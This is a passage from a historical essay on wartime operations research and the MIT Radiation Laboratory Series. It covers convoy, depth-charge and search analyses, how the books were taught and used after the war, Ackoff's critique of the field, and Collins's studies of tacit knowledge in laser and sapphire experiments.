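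The Navy's group stayed open, unlike the Rad Lab. The Navy planned to keep about 25 members under a contract with MIT, and by December 1945 some 15 to 20 veterans were interested in staying. According to CNA, their first task was to digest the lessons of the war. The classified edition of the textbook came out in 1946.

In the open edition of 1951, only the first and last chapters are new, and Morse and Kimball do not say which examples they changed in the other six. The new first chapter includes a case about a shop that wanted to know its share of all retail sales in its city. Its competitors kept their figures secret, and the newspapers printed only ratios, such as the city's sales this month divided by its sales last month. An analyst noticed that the papers sometimes corrected a ratio after a mistake in reporting sales. If a mistake of $100,000 in this month's sales changed the ratio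 by one percentage point, last month's total must have been $10 million. The shop could then work out every later total from the published ratios.

Secrecy still affected the open edition. Morse and Kimball refer readers to "Division 6, Volume 2B" for the proof of the sweep rate formula. This was Koopman's *Search and Screening*, which the Navy had not yet declassified. They also warn that many of the most instructive cases, in business as well as in war, will never appear in print.

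### The two companion volumes

Sternhell and Thorndike's *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* came out first, in April 1946. Its first part is a statistical history of the campaign, divided into seven periods by the U-boats' tactics. The second part analyses convoys, attacks, search, radar and defences against the acoustic torpedo, which homed on a ship's noise. Sternhell and Thorndike left out training, most intelligence work and the indirect effects of strategic bombing. They warned that the Allies' successful measures might not work in another war, because new weapons and countermeasures had kept overturning conclusions drawn during this one.

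*Search and Screening* contains the theory. Members of the group's mathematical section, which had about five people, wrote most of it. They explained how to calculate the chance of detection, divide search effort over an area and lay out patrols across an enemy's route.

Sternhell and Thorndike's chapter *Offensive Search* shows how the two volumes fit together. According to the theory, an aircraft looking for a surfaced submarine in clear weather effectively searched a strip 8 miles wide from 500 feet and 12 miles wide from 5,000 feet. In the Bay of Biscay in May 1943, higher patrols also made more sightings in the clearest weather, with 37 per 100 flights compared with 22 for aircraft below 2,000 feet.

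According to McCue's *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (1990), the war ended before anyone could combine the group's separate studies of search, attack and escort into a single analysis of the campaign. McCue later did so, drawing on Morse and Kimball's model of how U-boats circulated between their ports and the Atlantic.

### The method as a procedure

Morse and Kimball summarise their method at the end of the first chapter and add advice in the third and seventh. Put together, it comes to eight steps:

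1. Find an operation that people repeat many times under similar conditions.
2. Choose a measure of effectiveness for it.
3. Calculate that number from the records, to one significant figure.
4. Calculate the best value that is possible in theory.
5. If the two differ by less than a hemibel, look elsewhere. If they differ by more, sort the records by crew, equipment and tactics to find out why.
6. Change one thing, by a small amount at first, and see what happens to the measure.
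7. Test the explanation in an experiment under controlled conditions.
8. Report to the officer who can act on the result.

Bombing raids suit the first step because there are many of them and they are similar. Large fleet battles are too few and too complicated, and Morse and Kimball expected that strategy on that scale would always remain an art.

Morse and Kimball wanted records because they distrusted opinions, even those of people who had taken part. People tend to remember exciting events and forget the others, so a few dozen experienced officers could all be wrong in the same way. Morse and Kimball still wanted analysts at the bases, where they could question crews as soon as they landed and make sure the written reports contained usable facts.

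A bel is a factor of ten. A hemibel is half a bel on a logarithmic scale, or the square root of ten (about 3.2). Morse and Kimball usually round it to 3. They could use such a coarse unit because they were looking for large improvements. A single fault, such as badly trained crews or misused equipment, often held back a whole operation, and correcting it could improve results by a factor of 3 or 10. An analyst could find a fault of that size with numbers that were uncertain by a factor of 3. Rough work was also quick, and a commander often had to decide before anyone could finish a thorough study.

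Once crews have found a successful tactic, few of them depart far from it, so even more accurate reports would show an analyst only what small changes do. To judge a completely different tactic, the analyst needs a theory of the operation or long discussions with the people who carry it out.

### The washing line

Morse and Kimball call their first example "simple to the point of triviality". On the first day at a new field command, an analyst saw soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits after a meal. They had two tubs for washing and two for rinsing, but washing took three times as long as rinsing. The analyst suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing.

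Suppose washing takes 60 seconds and rinsing takes 20. Two washing tubs can handle two kits a minute and two rinsing tubs can handle six, so the rinsing tubs are idle two-thirds of the time. With three washing tubs and one rinsing tub, the soldiers can wash three kits a minute and rinse them at the same rate. The same four tubs then handle 50 per cent more kits.

On most days the queue disappeared altogether. Morse and Kimball explain that the longer a queue gets, the longer it tends to get, but simple arithmetic explains much of the improvement. If 50 soldiers arrive at a steady rate over 20 minutes, the old arrangement handles 40 in that time and leaves ten waiting. The new one could handle 60, so a queue forms only when several soldiers arrive together.

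The analyst did this without statistics, by asking how long a soldier spent at each tub. Morse and Kimball suggest that a scientist used to problems of flow was more likely to ask this. They add that soldiers in the queue may well have had the same idea, but that it never reached anyone who could rearrange the tubs.

### Convoy size

The washing line had an obvious measure, kits per minute. With convoys, an equally natural measure gave the wrong answer.

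The data came from attacks by packs of U-boats on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942. Analysts sorted the attacks by convoy size and found that a pack sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one. The purpose of a convoy is to get ships across the ocean, so the right measure is the percentage of ships lost on the way, rather than the number lost per attack. An attack that sinks four ships destroys 13 per cent of a convoy of 30 but less than 7 per cent of a convoy of 60.

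The analysts also sorted the attacks by the number of U-boats in the pack, n, and the number of escorts, c. If k is the number of merchant ships sunk per attack and l the number of U-boats sunk, then roughly

k ∝ n/c and l ∝ nc, so l/k ∝ c².

The exchange rate, l/k, is the number of U-boats sunk for each merchant ship lost. It increases as the square of the number of escorts because additional escorts both save ships and sink U-boats.

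This strengthens the case for large convoys, since combining two convoys also combines their escorts. Suppose two convoys, each with 30 ships and six escorts, are attacked once and lose four ships apiece. Together they lose eight of 60, or 13 per cent. If they sail as one convoy with 12 escorts, and a pack of the same size attacks once, it sinks two ships, or 3 per cent. The exchange rate is four times as high. If packs attacked the large convoy twice as often as either of the small ones, it would lose four ships, still half the original loss.

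The finding about convoy size was the most secure, because the average numbers of escorts and U-boats were about the same in each size group. The evidence on escorts was weaker, because pack size also tended to vary with the number of escorts, and the rule did not seem to hold for a single escort.

The authority in charge of convoys, which had asked for the study and could act on it, tried larger convoys, found that the results agreed with the prediction, and made the larger size standard. Morse and Kimball write that the eventual gain was much greater than predicted, because attacking North Atlantic convoys became so dangerous that the U-boats went elsewhere. Larger convoys probably account for only part of the gain, since escort carriers also came into use after the period the data covered.

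### Depth charges

Aircraft crews could not change the setting of a depth charge just before an attack, so they had to use one depth for every attack. The Royal Air Force's Coastal Command argued for a year about what it should be. Some squadrons chose 150 feet, apparently because they expected submarines to be submerged. But a crew could not see a submarine at that depth, and an explosion there would only shake a submarine near the surface. The next setting, 50 feet, was a compromise between those who wanted deep explosions and those who wanted shallow ones.

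Analysts then looked up where the submarines had been when the charges fell. In 40 per cent of attacks the submarine was on the surface, and in another 10 per cent part of it was still visible. Their reasoning can be written as

P(d) = ½p₁(d) + ½p₂(d),

where P is the average chance of success with a setting of d feet, p₁ the chance against a visible submarine and p₂ the chance against a submerged one. The equal halves seem to favour a compromise. But crews could aim much better at a submarine they could see, so p₂ was low whatever the setting, and the best depth was close to the one that made p₁ largest. A charge exploding at 50 feet was too far from a surfaced submarine to have much chance of sinking it. The analysts calculated that a setting of 25 feet would at least triple the average chance of success.

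Coastal Command set its depth charges to explode at 25 feet, and within a few months attacks were more than twice as effective. Morse and Kimball point out that getting a similar gain from a larger charge or better aiming equipment would have taken years of development and millions of dollars.

Their own account gives a reason for caution about the factor of two. Along with the new setting, pilots received an order not to attack a submarine that had been submerged for more than half a minute. The order alone would have raised the success rate, because it removed many of the least promising attacks. In the extreme case, if attacks on submerged submarines never succeeded and pilots stopped making them, the success rate would double without any change of setting. The shallower setting was probably still an improvement, but one cannot tell from the records how much of the gain it produced.

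### Sweep rate

Searching for submarines suited the method particularly well, since crews did it constantly and in much the same way. The number of contacts they made was a poor measure of how well they searched, because it also depended on how long they flew, how large the area was and how many submarines it contained. The operational sweep rate allows for all three:

Q = (C/T) ÷ (N/A) = CA/(NT).

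Here C is the number of contacts, T the hours of searching, N the average number of submarines present and A the area in square miles. Suppose that aircraft spend 1,000 hours searching 90,000 square miles containing three submarines and make ten contacts. They make 0.01 contacts an hour, and there is one submarine for every 30,000 square miles, so Q is 300 square miles an hour.

The theoretical sweep rate is easier to calculate. An aircraft that flies at speed v and can detect a submarine up to R miles away on either side sweeps a strip 2R miles wide, so

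Q = 2Rv.

Patrol aircraft flew at about 150 knots and could see a surfaced submarine about 10 miles away on either side, so in theory each could search 3,000 square miles an hour. In practice they often achieved only about a tenth of this, a gap of two hemibels (a hemibel is a factor of about three). Morse and Kimball attribute at least one hemibel to the time that submarines spent submerged, and part of the other to lookouts. A plane could fly for six months or more without a sighting, and lookouts' performance could easily fall below a third of its best unless crews had regular competitive practice.

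The same comparison could show that there was little to improve. An American submarine on patrol covered about 200 miles a day and could see a merchant ship 15 to 20 miles away, so its theoretical sweep rate was 6,000 to 8,000 square miles a day. In two of the three patrol regions, the operational rate was close to the theoretical one. The submarines there were finding nearly all the ships they could be expected to find, so better lookouts or equipment would have made little difference.

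In one region, patrol aircraft had a sweep rate a hemibel below that of the neighbouring regions. Three-quarters of the flying there was close to shore and less than 1 per cent was in the outer zone. Planning officers saw that crews made most of their contacts near the coast and might have sent even more aircraft there. But the contacts were there because the aircraft were. For each hour flown, the outer zone produced about ten times as many. *Offensive Search* has similar figures for patrols off Morocco, where the expected number of contacts assumes an effective strip five miles wide:

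| Miles from base | Contacts expected | Contacts made | Percentage achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 83 | 5 | 6 |
| 200–400 | 58 | 5 | 9 |
| 400–600 | 30 | 10 | 33 |
| 600–800 | 20 | 6 | 30 |

When commanders in the first region moved some flying out to sea, the submarines there soon became more cautious. An hour of flying in the outer zone was still about three times as productive as one near the coast. The commanders did not move all the aircraft, because patrols were also needed near the shore for other purposes.

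The sweep rate was also useful for planning. Nearly all U-boats based in France had to cross the Bay of Biscay, spending at least about 13 hours on the surface. If r submarines cross in a month of 720 hours and each spends t hours on the surface, the average number on the surface is rt/720. Aircraft that fly h hours should therefore make Qhrt/(720A) contacts. To make one contact per crossing, they need

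h = 720A/(Qt).

The Bay patrols covered about 90,000 square miles. The answer is about 6,000 hours a month for the older radar, which had a sweep rate of about 800 square miles an hour, and 1,800 for centimetre-wave radar, which had a rate of about 2,800.

From June to September 1942, British crews, who did not yet have the newer radar, averaged 3,400 flying hours a month. By this calculation they should have sighted about 40 of the 71 submarines that crossed each month, and they made 30 sightings. Over the next four months they flew slightly more but averaged only 15 sightings a month for 117 crossings. Bad winter weather may have contributed, but Sternhell and Thorndike mainly blame a new German receiver that warned U-boats of the older radar. Sightings recovered after the British began using centimetre-wave radar, which the receiver could not detect. In June and July 1943 there were slightly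 more sightings than crossings. McCue later adjusted the monthly sweep rates for the seasons and found that the seasons did not fully explain the rises and falls.

### Operational experiments

Records often fit several explanations. Crews in one command of long-range bombers attacking Japan began to spend a little over a tenth of their flying time on practice. The analysts measured each aircraft's effectiveness by multiplying its hours on bombing missions by its load and its accuracy. This figure rose about tenfold in three months. Morse and Kimball thought practice was the main cause, but the weather, the formations and the loading of the aircraft had also changed.

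Morse and Kimball recommended experiments in which average crews use the equipment while trained observers record what happens without interfering. The experimenters should begin with a rough theory, so that they know which variables matter. They should rely on stopwatches and cameras rather than impressions, and work out results during the trials, while they can still repeat a doubtful trial.

The trial also has to resemble battle. A pilot who fires several hundred rockets on the same land range for weeks learns to use its landmarks to correct his aim, but in action he would make only one or two passes at a ship. Morse and Kimball wanted several squadrons to fire at a target towed at sea, from different directions relative to the wind.

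One of their worked examples separates errors of aim from the scatter of the bombs themselves. Twenty salvos of two bombs each are dropped at a target. An error of aim moves both bombs together, so the distance between them depends only on their own scatter. If σₐ is the standard deviation of the aiming error, σ_b that of the bombs' scatter and σ_M that of the midpoints of the salvos, then for two bombs

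σ_M² = σₐ² + σ_b²/2.

Individual bombs fall with a standard deviation of 18 feet from their midpoint, so the bomb scatter, σ_b, is 18√2, or 25 feet. The midpoints have a standard deviation of 161 feet, so the aiming error, σₐ, is about 160 feet. Eliminating the bombs' scatter would reduce the midpoints' standard deviation by only about a foot, so getting more hits depends mainly on better aim.

### Rules and examples

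A newcomer could follow the advice on experiments almost as a checklist. Morse and Kimball are much less definite about how to choose a measure of effectiveness, although they say this choice is often all-important. The measure should reflect what people want from the operation, and the executive may have to help choose it. Beyond that, readers have to learn mainly from the cases.

In one case, the British had put anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships in the Mediterranean to protect them, so the right measure of the guns was whether the ships survived. The gunners shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which made the guns look like a waste. Analysts then compared ships that fired with ships that did not, and found that gunfire spoiled the pilots' aim enough to improve a ship's chance of survival considerably.

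In another case, the Admiralty's analysts compared damaged cruisers with sunk ones by counting the months each was out of service. They treated a sunk cruiser as a loss of 36 months, the time needed to build a replacement. By this measure, a torpedo hit was about three times as serious as a bomb hit, even though bombs had caused more than half the casualties.

Readers can see why these measures were good choices, but they still have to find the right one for a new problem. Morse and Kimball admit that the work requires "a certain flair", which comes with practice and is hard to put into words. McCue considers the choice of measure overwhelmingly important, and thought in 1990 that later analysts had rarely matched the wartime group's success at it.

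The cases also include a study of torpedoes that is an exception to two of the book's rules. Morse and Kimball say that reports should usually give conclusions without recommendations, and that differences of less than a hemibel seldom matter at first, but this study ended with a recommendation based on a much smaller difference. The electric torpedo left no wake, which was supposed to protect the submarine that fired it, but it travelled at 29 knots, compared with 46 for the steam torpedo. Against merchant ships, the proportion of successful salvos was 1.14 times as high with steam torpedoes. The analysts estimated that if American submarines had carried only electric torpedoes in 1944, Japan would have lost about 100 fewer merchant ships than if they had carried only steam ones, and that the change would probably not have saved any submarines. They recommended steam torpedoes against merchant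 ships and electric ones against large warships, where the electric torpedo did slightly better. The 14 per cent difference mattered because the submarines were making so many attacks, but Morse and Kimball give no rule for deciding when a difference that small is worth studying.

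## How the books were taught and used

Physics Today reported that McGraw-Hill had sold more than 150,000 copies of the Series by March 1951, when the last technical volume came out. That is an average of about 5,600 copies a volume, although some volumes had been on sale for four years and others for much less. OSRD's order of about 400 sets made up at most 7 per cent of these copies, so nearly all went to other buyers.

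These were large sales for specialised books that cost around $7 each, but they do not show who read them. About 6,200 people had worked at the Rad Lab at some point, more than bought the average volume. Many early buyers may have been radar veterans who wanted a record of what they already knew.

### Pierce's reviews

John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories reviewed five of the volumes in 1948. In June he covered those on Loran, klystrons, duplexers and receivers, and called them "mines of information both theoretical and empirical". He thought it futile for any one person to criticise them in much detail. The klystron volume had material unavailable elsewhere, and the duplexer volume had a surprising amount about waveguides in general.

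He blamed the weaknesses in organisation on the books having been written by many authors, as an assigned task, to a deadline that they missed. He also found too little connection with earlier work. Some references were missing, and in one place a technical term, the Kipp point, was confused with an author's name, presumably Julian Knipp's. Missing references would have mattered most to newcomers, since someone from a wartime laboratory could ask a former colleague where an idea came from.

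In September Pierce compared the 725-page *Microwave Transmission Circuits*, which cost $8.50, with a 248-page book by Theodore Moreno that cost $4. He thought Moreno's book explained the basic quantities simply for a novice, with concrete examples, and that the Rad Lab volume was valuable chiefly for its extensive measurements. He also corrected the Rad Lab volume's first chapter, which states as a fundamental fact that the electric and magnetic fields in any electromagnetic wave are at right angles. This is true of a single plane wave but not always of overlapping waves. In his reviews he recommended the Series more as a reference for people who already knew the subject than as a set of textbooks.

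The historian Buderi calls the Series an "occupational bible" for at least a generation of microwave physicists and engineers. Brown, another historian, wrote in 1999 that almost every electronics engineer and experimental physicist had volumes of it on the shelf for more than a generation.

MIT's Kent Lundberg quotes Bissell's reading of the Series as a political statement. About 125 of the sets that OSRD bought were for exchange with other countries. This fits Bissell's reading but is weak evidence for it, because libraries routinely exchange scientific books.

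### The servomechanisms volume

*Theory of Servomechanisms* has the best-documented history as a textbook. Bissell judged it perhaps the most influential American publication on control in the 1940s. In a 2000 essay on wartime radar, the historian David Mindell calls it a canonical text that introduced a generation of engineers to a new discipline.

MIT's *The First Dozen Control Books in English* lists eight control books published before the 1947 volume. The earliest dates from 1942, and two from 1945 are by Hendrik Bode and LeRoy MacColl of Bell Labs, who wrote one each. The 1947 volume had the advantage of combining the general theory with a detailed account of a real machine, the SCR-584, so a lecturer could teach both from one book.

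The subject of control was still unsettled. Getting joked in the opening chapter that servo engineers found it nearly as hard to agree on what a servo was as theologians did to agree on sin. Bissell (1996), in *Textbooks and subtexts*, found that by the end of the 1940s textbooks already presented control as a unified, coherent subject and left out the debates engineers had been having at their meetings. He compares them to textbooks written after a scientific revolution, which hide that it happened. A unified account is easier to teach, but it did not show students what engineers had recently disagreed about. Getting's open doubts about the root-mean-square criterion are an exception.

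### Readers with no connection to the laboratory

Some of the best evidence that strangers learned from the Series comes from engineers' recollections. One engineer recalled on the electronics website Hackaday that their company bought a complete set for its library in the late 1980s. The engineer did not see at first how books about vacuum tubes would help people who worked with integrated circuits, but later used several of them. Colleagues took the antenna volume from one another's desks. The engineer often used the *Waveguide Handbook* and learned a lot from the Loran volume for a project involving time-of-flight calculations.

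Readers of the article described their own use of the Series. One, born in 1936, found it in the New York State Library while at high school, copied out ten chapters of *Waveforms* by hand and chose electronics as a career. Another was developing a 24-gigahertz Doppler device in the late 1990s, and its circuit was wasting at least half the signal power. The duplexer volume described the type of junction the design needed.

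This reader wrongly believed that nobody had used 24 gigahertz in the 1940s, and thought the old design worked because its geometry could be scaled. A waveguide part with every dimension halved does behave in nearly the same way at half the wavelength. But 24 gigahertz corresponds to a wavelength of 1.25 centimetres, and Purcell's group had moved radar to that band during the war.

People chose to post these memories on a website, and anyone who had found the books useless had little reason to write. The memories still show that an engineer could use one of the volumes to solve a design problem half a century later, without having known its authors.

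The ten-year limit on copyright also made it easier to keep the books in print. A Massachusetts firm reprinted the servomechanisms volume by James and colleagues in 1963, six years after its copyright expired. The same firm reprinted the whole set as *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Radiation Laboratory series* (1964), and 12 libraries in Japan hold its edition of *Threshold Signals*. Artech House, a technical publisher, later put all 28 volumes on two CD-ROMs as *M.I.T. Radiation Laboratory Series* (1999). It described the work as "historic," which suggests that it expected some customers to want the set as history.

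### Veterans who became teachers

People, rather than books, brought universities much of what they taught about microwaves after the war. In *Reflections on an Extraordinary Educational Venture*, Reintjes (1997) describes MIT's Radar School, which was separate from the Rad Lab. It began in June 1941, when two instructors learned on a Saturday that about 80 officers would arrive on Monday for a three-month course. By the end of the war some 8,800 officers and men had completed its programmes.

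According to Reintjes, American electrical engineering courses before the war were strong on power and machinery but weak on electronics and high-frequency fields. The Radar School's staff had taught these weaker subjects repeatedly, and when the school closed, many of them joined university faculties. They also had their own textbook, *Principles of Radar*, which was a standard reference for many years, so even their influence through print did not depend on the Series.

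These teachers could also find out what their students misunderstood. In one short quiz, several students wrote that "polished iron beads" could support the inner conductor of a coaxial line. The lecturers had said "polystyrene beads", and they began to speak more clearly. The Series provided no such way to check its readers' understanding.

Reintjes was speaking at a reunion of former students and may have been generous in his claims. But the IEEE History Center's *MIT Radiation Laboratory oral history collection* (1991) makes a similar claim about the Rad Lab's own staff, saying that many went into industry and universities and "profoundly affected" research and technical education there.

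Dates sometimes show whether knowledge spread through people or through the books. Buderi connects the transistor with wartime research on silicon and germanium for radar receivers, from which scientists had learned how to melt, etch and dope these materials. Bell's physicists made the first transistor in December 1947, before *Crystal Rectifiers*, the volume on this research, came out in 1948. The knowledge must have reached them in other ways, such as through colleagues and wartime reports.

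Rabi had feared that a single company would keep microwave knowledge to itself, and Buderi also credits the Series with preventing this. That claim is harder to judge, because thousands of veterans were taking the same knowledge to universities and other companies at the same time.

### Operations research becomes a university subject

Operations research had far fewer veterans. Merrill, a retired Navy engineer who writes about the history of undersea technology, estimates that fewer than 300 people in Britain and the United States had introduced it to the armed forces. If it was to spread to industry, most of the people doing it would have to learn it after the war.

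MIT offered a summer course on non-military operations research in 1948, three years before the public could buy Morse and Kimball's book. The Navy ordered its postgraduate school to set up a programme in 1950, and that school awarded the first master's degree in the subject. In May 1952, 73 people from universities, the armed forces and business met to found the Operations Research Society of America, with Morse as its first president. MIT and Johns Hopkins awarded their first degrees in operations research in 1955, and the Case Institute of Technology followed in 1957. By 1962 MIT, Johns Hopkins and Case had awarded a total of 31 doctorates and 76 master's degrees. The society had 5,000 members by 1964.

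Merrill reports that the open edition of *Methods of Operations Research* was well received and later appeared in Russian and Japanese. The National Research Council's *Operations Research*, a 1951 report by a committee that included Morse and Kittel, recommended the book especially to scientists who wanted to know more.

The committee was trying to win over executives as well as scientists, and it made a stronger claim about at least one wartime result than the textbook did. It said the new depth-charge setting made air attacks on submarines five times as effective, whereas Morse and Kimball say more than twice as effective.

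The committee also thought that scientists from almost any field could do the work. A geneticist had reorganised aircraft maintenance for the Royal Air Force, and a theoretical astronomer had measured how much a department store gained from its newspaper advertising. Besides scientific training, a recruit needed a flair for picking out the problems that mattered most in practice. A university could teach probability and statistics, but it was less clear how it could teach this flair.

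### From field data to technique

The change in the subject was already visible in 1953 in *Book Reviews*, in which Mood, Horvath and colleagues covered 12 publications for the new society's journal. The statistician A. M. Mood reviewed Morse and Kimball's textbook. Seven of the other 11 publications were about mathematics, statistics, logic or mathematical economics, including an introduction to linear programming, a method of finding the best mix of activities when resources are limited and the total cost and output are simple sums.

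The historian William Thomas writes in OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015) that wartime analysts had used little mathematical modelling, but that by the mid-1950s the profession was adopting linear programming, inventory theory and queueing theory, none of which had begun as operations research. Within a few years, he writes, these methods largely defined the field.

The washing line in Morse and Kimball's book shows how a problem changes when it becomes a classroom exercise. A lecturer might simplify the line to a single server. If people arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the time each takes also varies at random, with an average service rate μ, then the average wait before service is

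W = λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

With 2.5 arrivals a minute and a service rate of three a minute, the wait is 1 minute 40 seconds. If the service rate falls to two a minute, the formula no longer applies, because the queue grows without limit. A student can learn this calculation in an hour, and a lecturer can mark the answer. But the student is given the arrival and service rates, whereas the wartime analyst first had to notice that the tubs were badly divided and find somebody who could rearrange them.

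Universities had practical reasons to prefer such exercises. Their students had no fleet to observe, and Morse and Kimball had warned that many of the best cases would stay secret. New techniques also gave academics something to publish and made the field distinctive. The National Research Council's committee had admitted that without the skilled use of scientific method, little would separate operations research from existing management techniques.

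OR/MS Today's *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009) quotes a report in *The Economist* on an international conference held in Oxford in September 1957. According to the report, the American speakers were more concerned with elaborating techniques and studying large systems, while British speakers described practical cases. The same year, C. West Churchman, Russell Ackoff and Leonard Arnoff published *Introduction to Operations Research*, one of the first of a new generation of textbooks. Its German translation gave many business students in Germany their first contact with the subject.

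### Ackoff's complaint and the replies

Ackoff and his colleagues set up one of the world's first operations research departments, at Case, and he was president of the field's American society in 1956 and 1957. Ackoff (1979) declared American operations research dead in *The Future of Operational Research is Past* and accepted a share of the blame.

He thought that universities and professional societies were chiefly responsible. By the mid-1960s, he wrote, people who had never practised operations research taught most American courses, and their students learned a textbook version of it. The field came to be identified with models and algorithms instead of the ability to formulate a manager's problem, solve it and keep the solution working as conditions changed. People now chose problems to suit the available techniques, whereas in the first two decades they had chosen methods to suit the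 problems. He also objected to the field's idea of an optimal solution and its pursuit of objectivity.

*Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), a McGee's Musings blog post that reproduces long passages of the paper, includes a similar lesson from the theatre. Its author, who paid for part of college by working as a stage carpenter, found that one could usually adapt a tool to the problem but rarely the reverse.

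Others were worried too. *Changing the Future of Operations Research*, an article published the same year, warned that other fields might absorb the subject if it did not change course.

Hansen (1989) replied that the classical approach, based on mathematical programming, was still valid. In a humorous column from INFORMS (2010), an older analyst recalls asking Ackoff how far he would trust a doctor who pronounced the same patient dead three times, at ten-year intervals. Ackoff laughed. Operations research did look healthy by some measures. Merrill cites an official count of about 63,000 operations research analysts in the United States in 2008. But Ackoff had also predicted that analysts would be pushed away from senior managers and major decisions, and the number of jobs does not show whether he was wrong about that.

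Thomas gives a better answer, suggesting that the turn to mathematics may have separated what was valuable in operations research from what was not. The early advocates had very large ambitions. In 1951, for example, Ellis Johnson, who ran the Army's operations research office, proposed a White House group to work on national political objectives. Such advocates often underestimated existing managers and consultants, and struggled to show what they could add. The mathematical techniques had a narrower use, but they were clearly new and valuable.

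Thomas also argues that theory could capture practical judgement. During the war, quality inspectors noticed that they could often stop testing a batch early, once the result seemed obvious. The statistician Abraham Wald turned this intuition into an exact procedure called sequential analysis.

Suppose an inspector has to decide whether 5 per cent or 20 per cent of a large batch is defective. A defective item is four times as likely in the worse batch, so each one multiplies the evidence against the batch by 4. Each good item multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the inspector accepts roughly a 5 per cent chance of each kind of mistake, Wald's rule is to reject the batch when the product of these factors reaches 19 and accept it when the product falls to 1/19. Three defective items at the start are enough to reject the batch, and 18 good ones at the start are enough to accept it.

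A newcomer can apply Wald's rule without the inspectors' experience, so the rule is codification in the full sense. This weakens Ackoff's case against technique as such, but it does not resolve his complaint about teaching, because someone must first decide what counts as a defect and how serious each kind of mistake would be. These decisions resemble the choice of a measure of effectiveness, which Morse and Kimball had taught mainly through cases.

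### Which book aged faster

*Methods of Operations Research* became dated as a textbook sooner than the Radiation Laboratory Series did. Students had a larger civilian textbook to replace it within six years of its open edition. Engineers were still borrowing volumes of the Series from one another forty years after publication.

One reason is that many of the Navy's numbers described particular crews, weapons and enemies. The sweep rate of the older radar in the Bay of Biscay became a poor guide as soon as U-boats carried a receiver that detected the radar's signal. By contrast, Marcuvitz's graphs are as accurate now as they were in 1951, because the susceptance of a gap in a waveguide depends on ratios of lengths.

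However, transistors and digital computers made many of the circuits and mechanical computers described in the Series obsolete. The engineer who wrote for Hackaday thinks the theoretical volumes are still valid, though newer books are easier to find, and recommends the circuit designs to people who enjoy old electronics.

Morse and Kimball's advice on method did not go out of date in the same way, but many courses dropped it because an ordinary classroom lacks both an operation to observe and someone with the authority to change it. The Navy's postgraduate school was better placed to teach it because it could recruit serving officers as students. By 2001 the school had about 3,300 operations research alumni, including members of the armed forces of 31 other countries.

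## What readers cannot get from print

The engineers who used the Series to solve problems decades later already knew a good deal of electronics. Their success shows that a skilled reader can find a missing fact or design in a book, but it does not show whether a book can teach an unfamiliar skill. Sociologists have studied that question more directly by following laboratories that tried to copy another's work.

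### Copying a laser

A gas laser can give more power at higher pressure, but an electric discharge through dense gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser rather than along it. The device worked at atmospheric pressure and became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The laboratory kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

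In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the skill of building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the lasers or were trying to, by asking each one who else was doing it. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a search of citations turned up no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it either worked or didn't, so nobody could argue about whether a laboratory had succeeded.

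Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with preprints and internal reports. Those who had built one had learned how through visits and telephone calls, or from people who moved between laboratories.

Some of the gaps in the articles were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough "to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. British university groups, who saw each other as rivals, answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing more.

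Other gaps had nothing to do with secrecy. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. A group that tried to do this could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought that contact between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

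Collins gave a simpler example in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Circuit diagrams do not show distances, so someone working from a correct one would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance would stop the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

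People who knew the details but had not built a laser could not teach others to build one. Two of Collins's interviewees described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but no working laser.

Collins admitted that he had chosen an unusually favourable case. The field was so new that the builders themselves did not understand the device. One had four contradictory theories of how it worked and compared the job to the "black art" of building radar transmitters. Researchers had also written the early articles mainly to claim priority, so the articles' failure as instructions is weak evidence about a book like *Microwave Magnetrons*, which was meant to enable readers to build magnetrons.

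A fairer test was just beginning when Collins wrote. An American university group had decided to build a laser from a new article that gave scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making a special cutting tool. They began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right. After the call, they changed the electrodes from aluminium to graphite and decided to have someone else machine them. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work.

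### The ringing of sapphire

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a case in which part of the method had been in print for years. Physicists who were designing detectors for gravitational waves wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time when struck. Their measure of this was Q, the quantity that Rieke used for his magnetron cavities. In a crystal that rings at frequency f, the amplitude after a time t has fallen by a factor of

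e^(−πft/Q).

By the summer of 1999, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting quality factors of up to 4 × 10⁸ in sapphire for about twenty years. A crystal with that quality factor, vibrating 40,000 times a second, takes 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia had tried to match this, but until that summer nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, at which the amplitude halves in less than five minutes.

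The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration die away. The thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air all take energy from the crystal, and the losses add:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else).

If a crystal's own Q is 4 × 10⁸ and the measurement gives 5 × 10⁷, seven-eighths of the lost energy goes into the apparatus. A low result could therefore mean clumsy technique or a poor crystal, and the Western groups could not tell which. Some suspected that the Russians had special crystals, and some did not trust the Russian figures.

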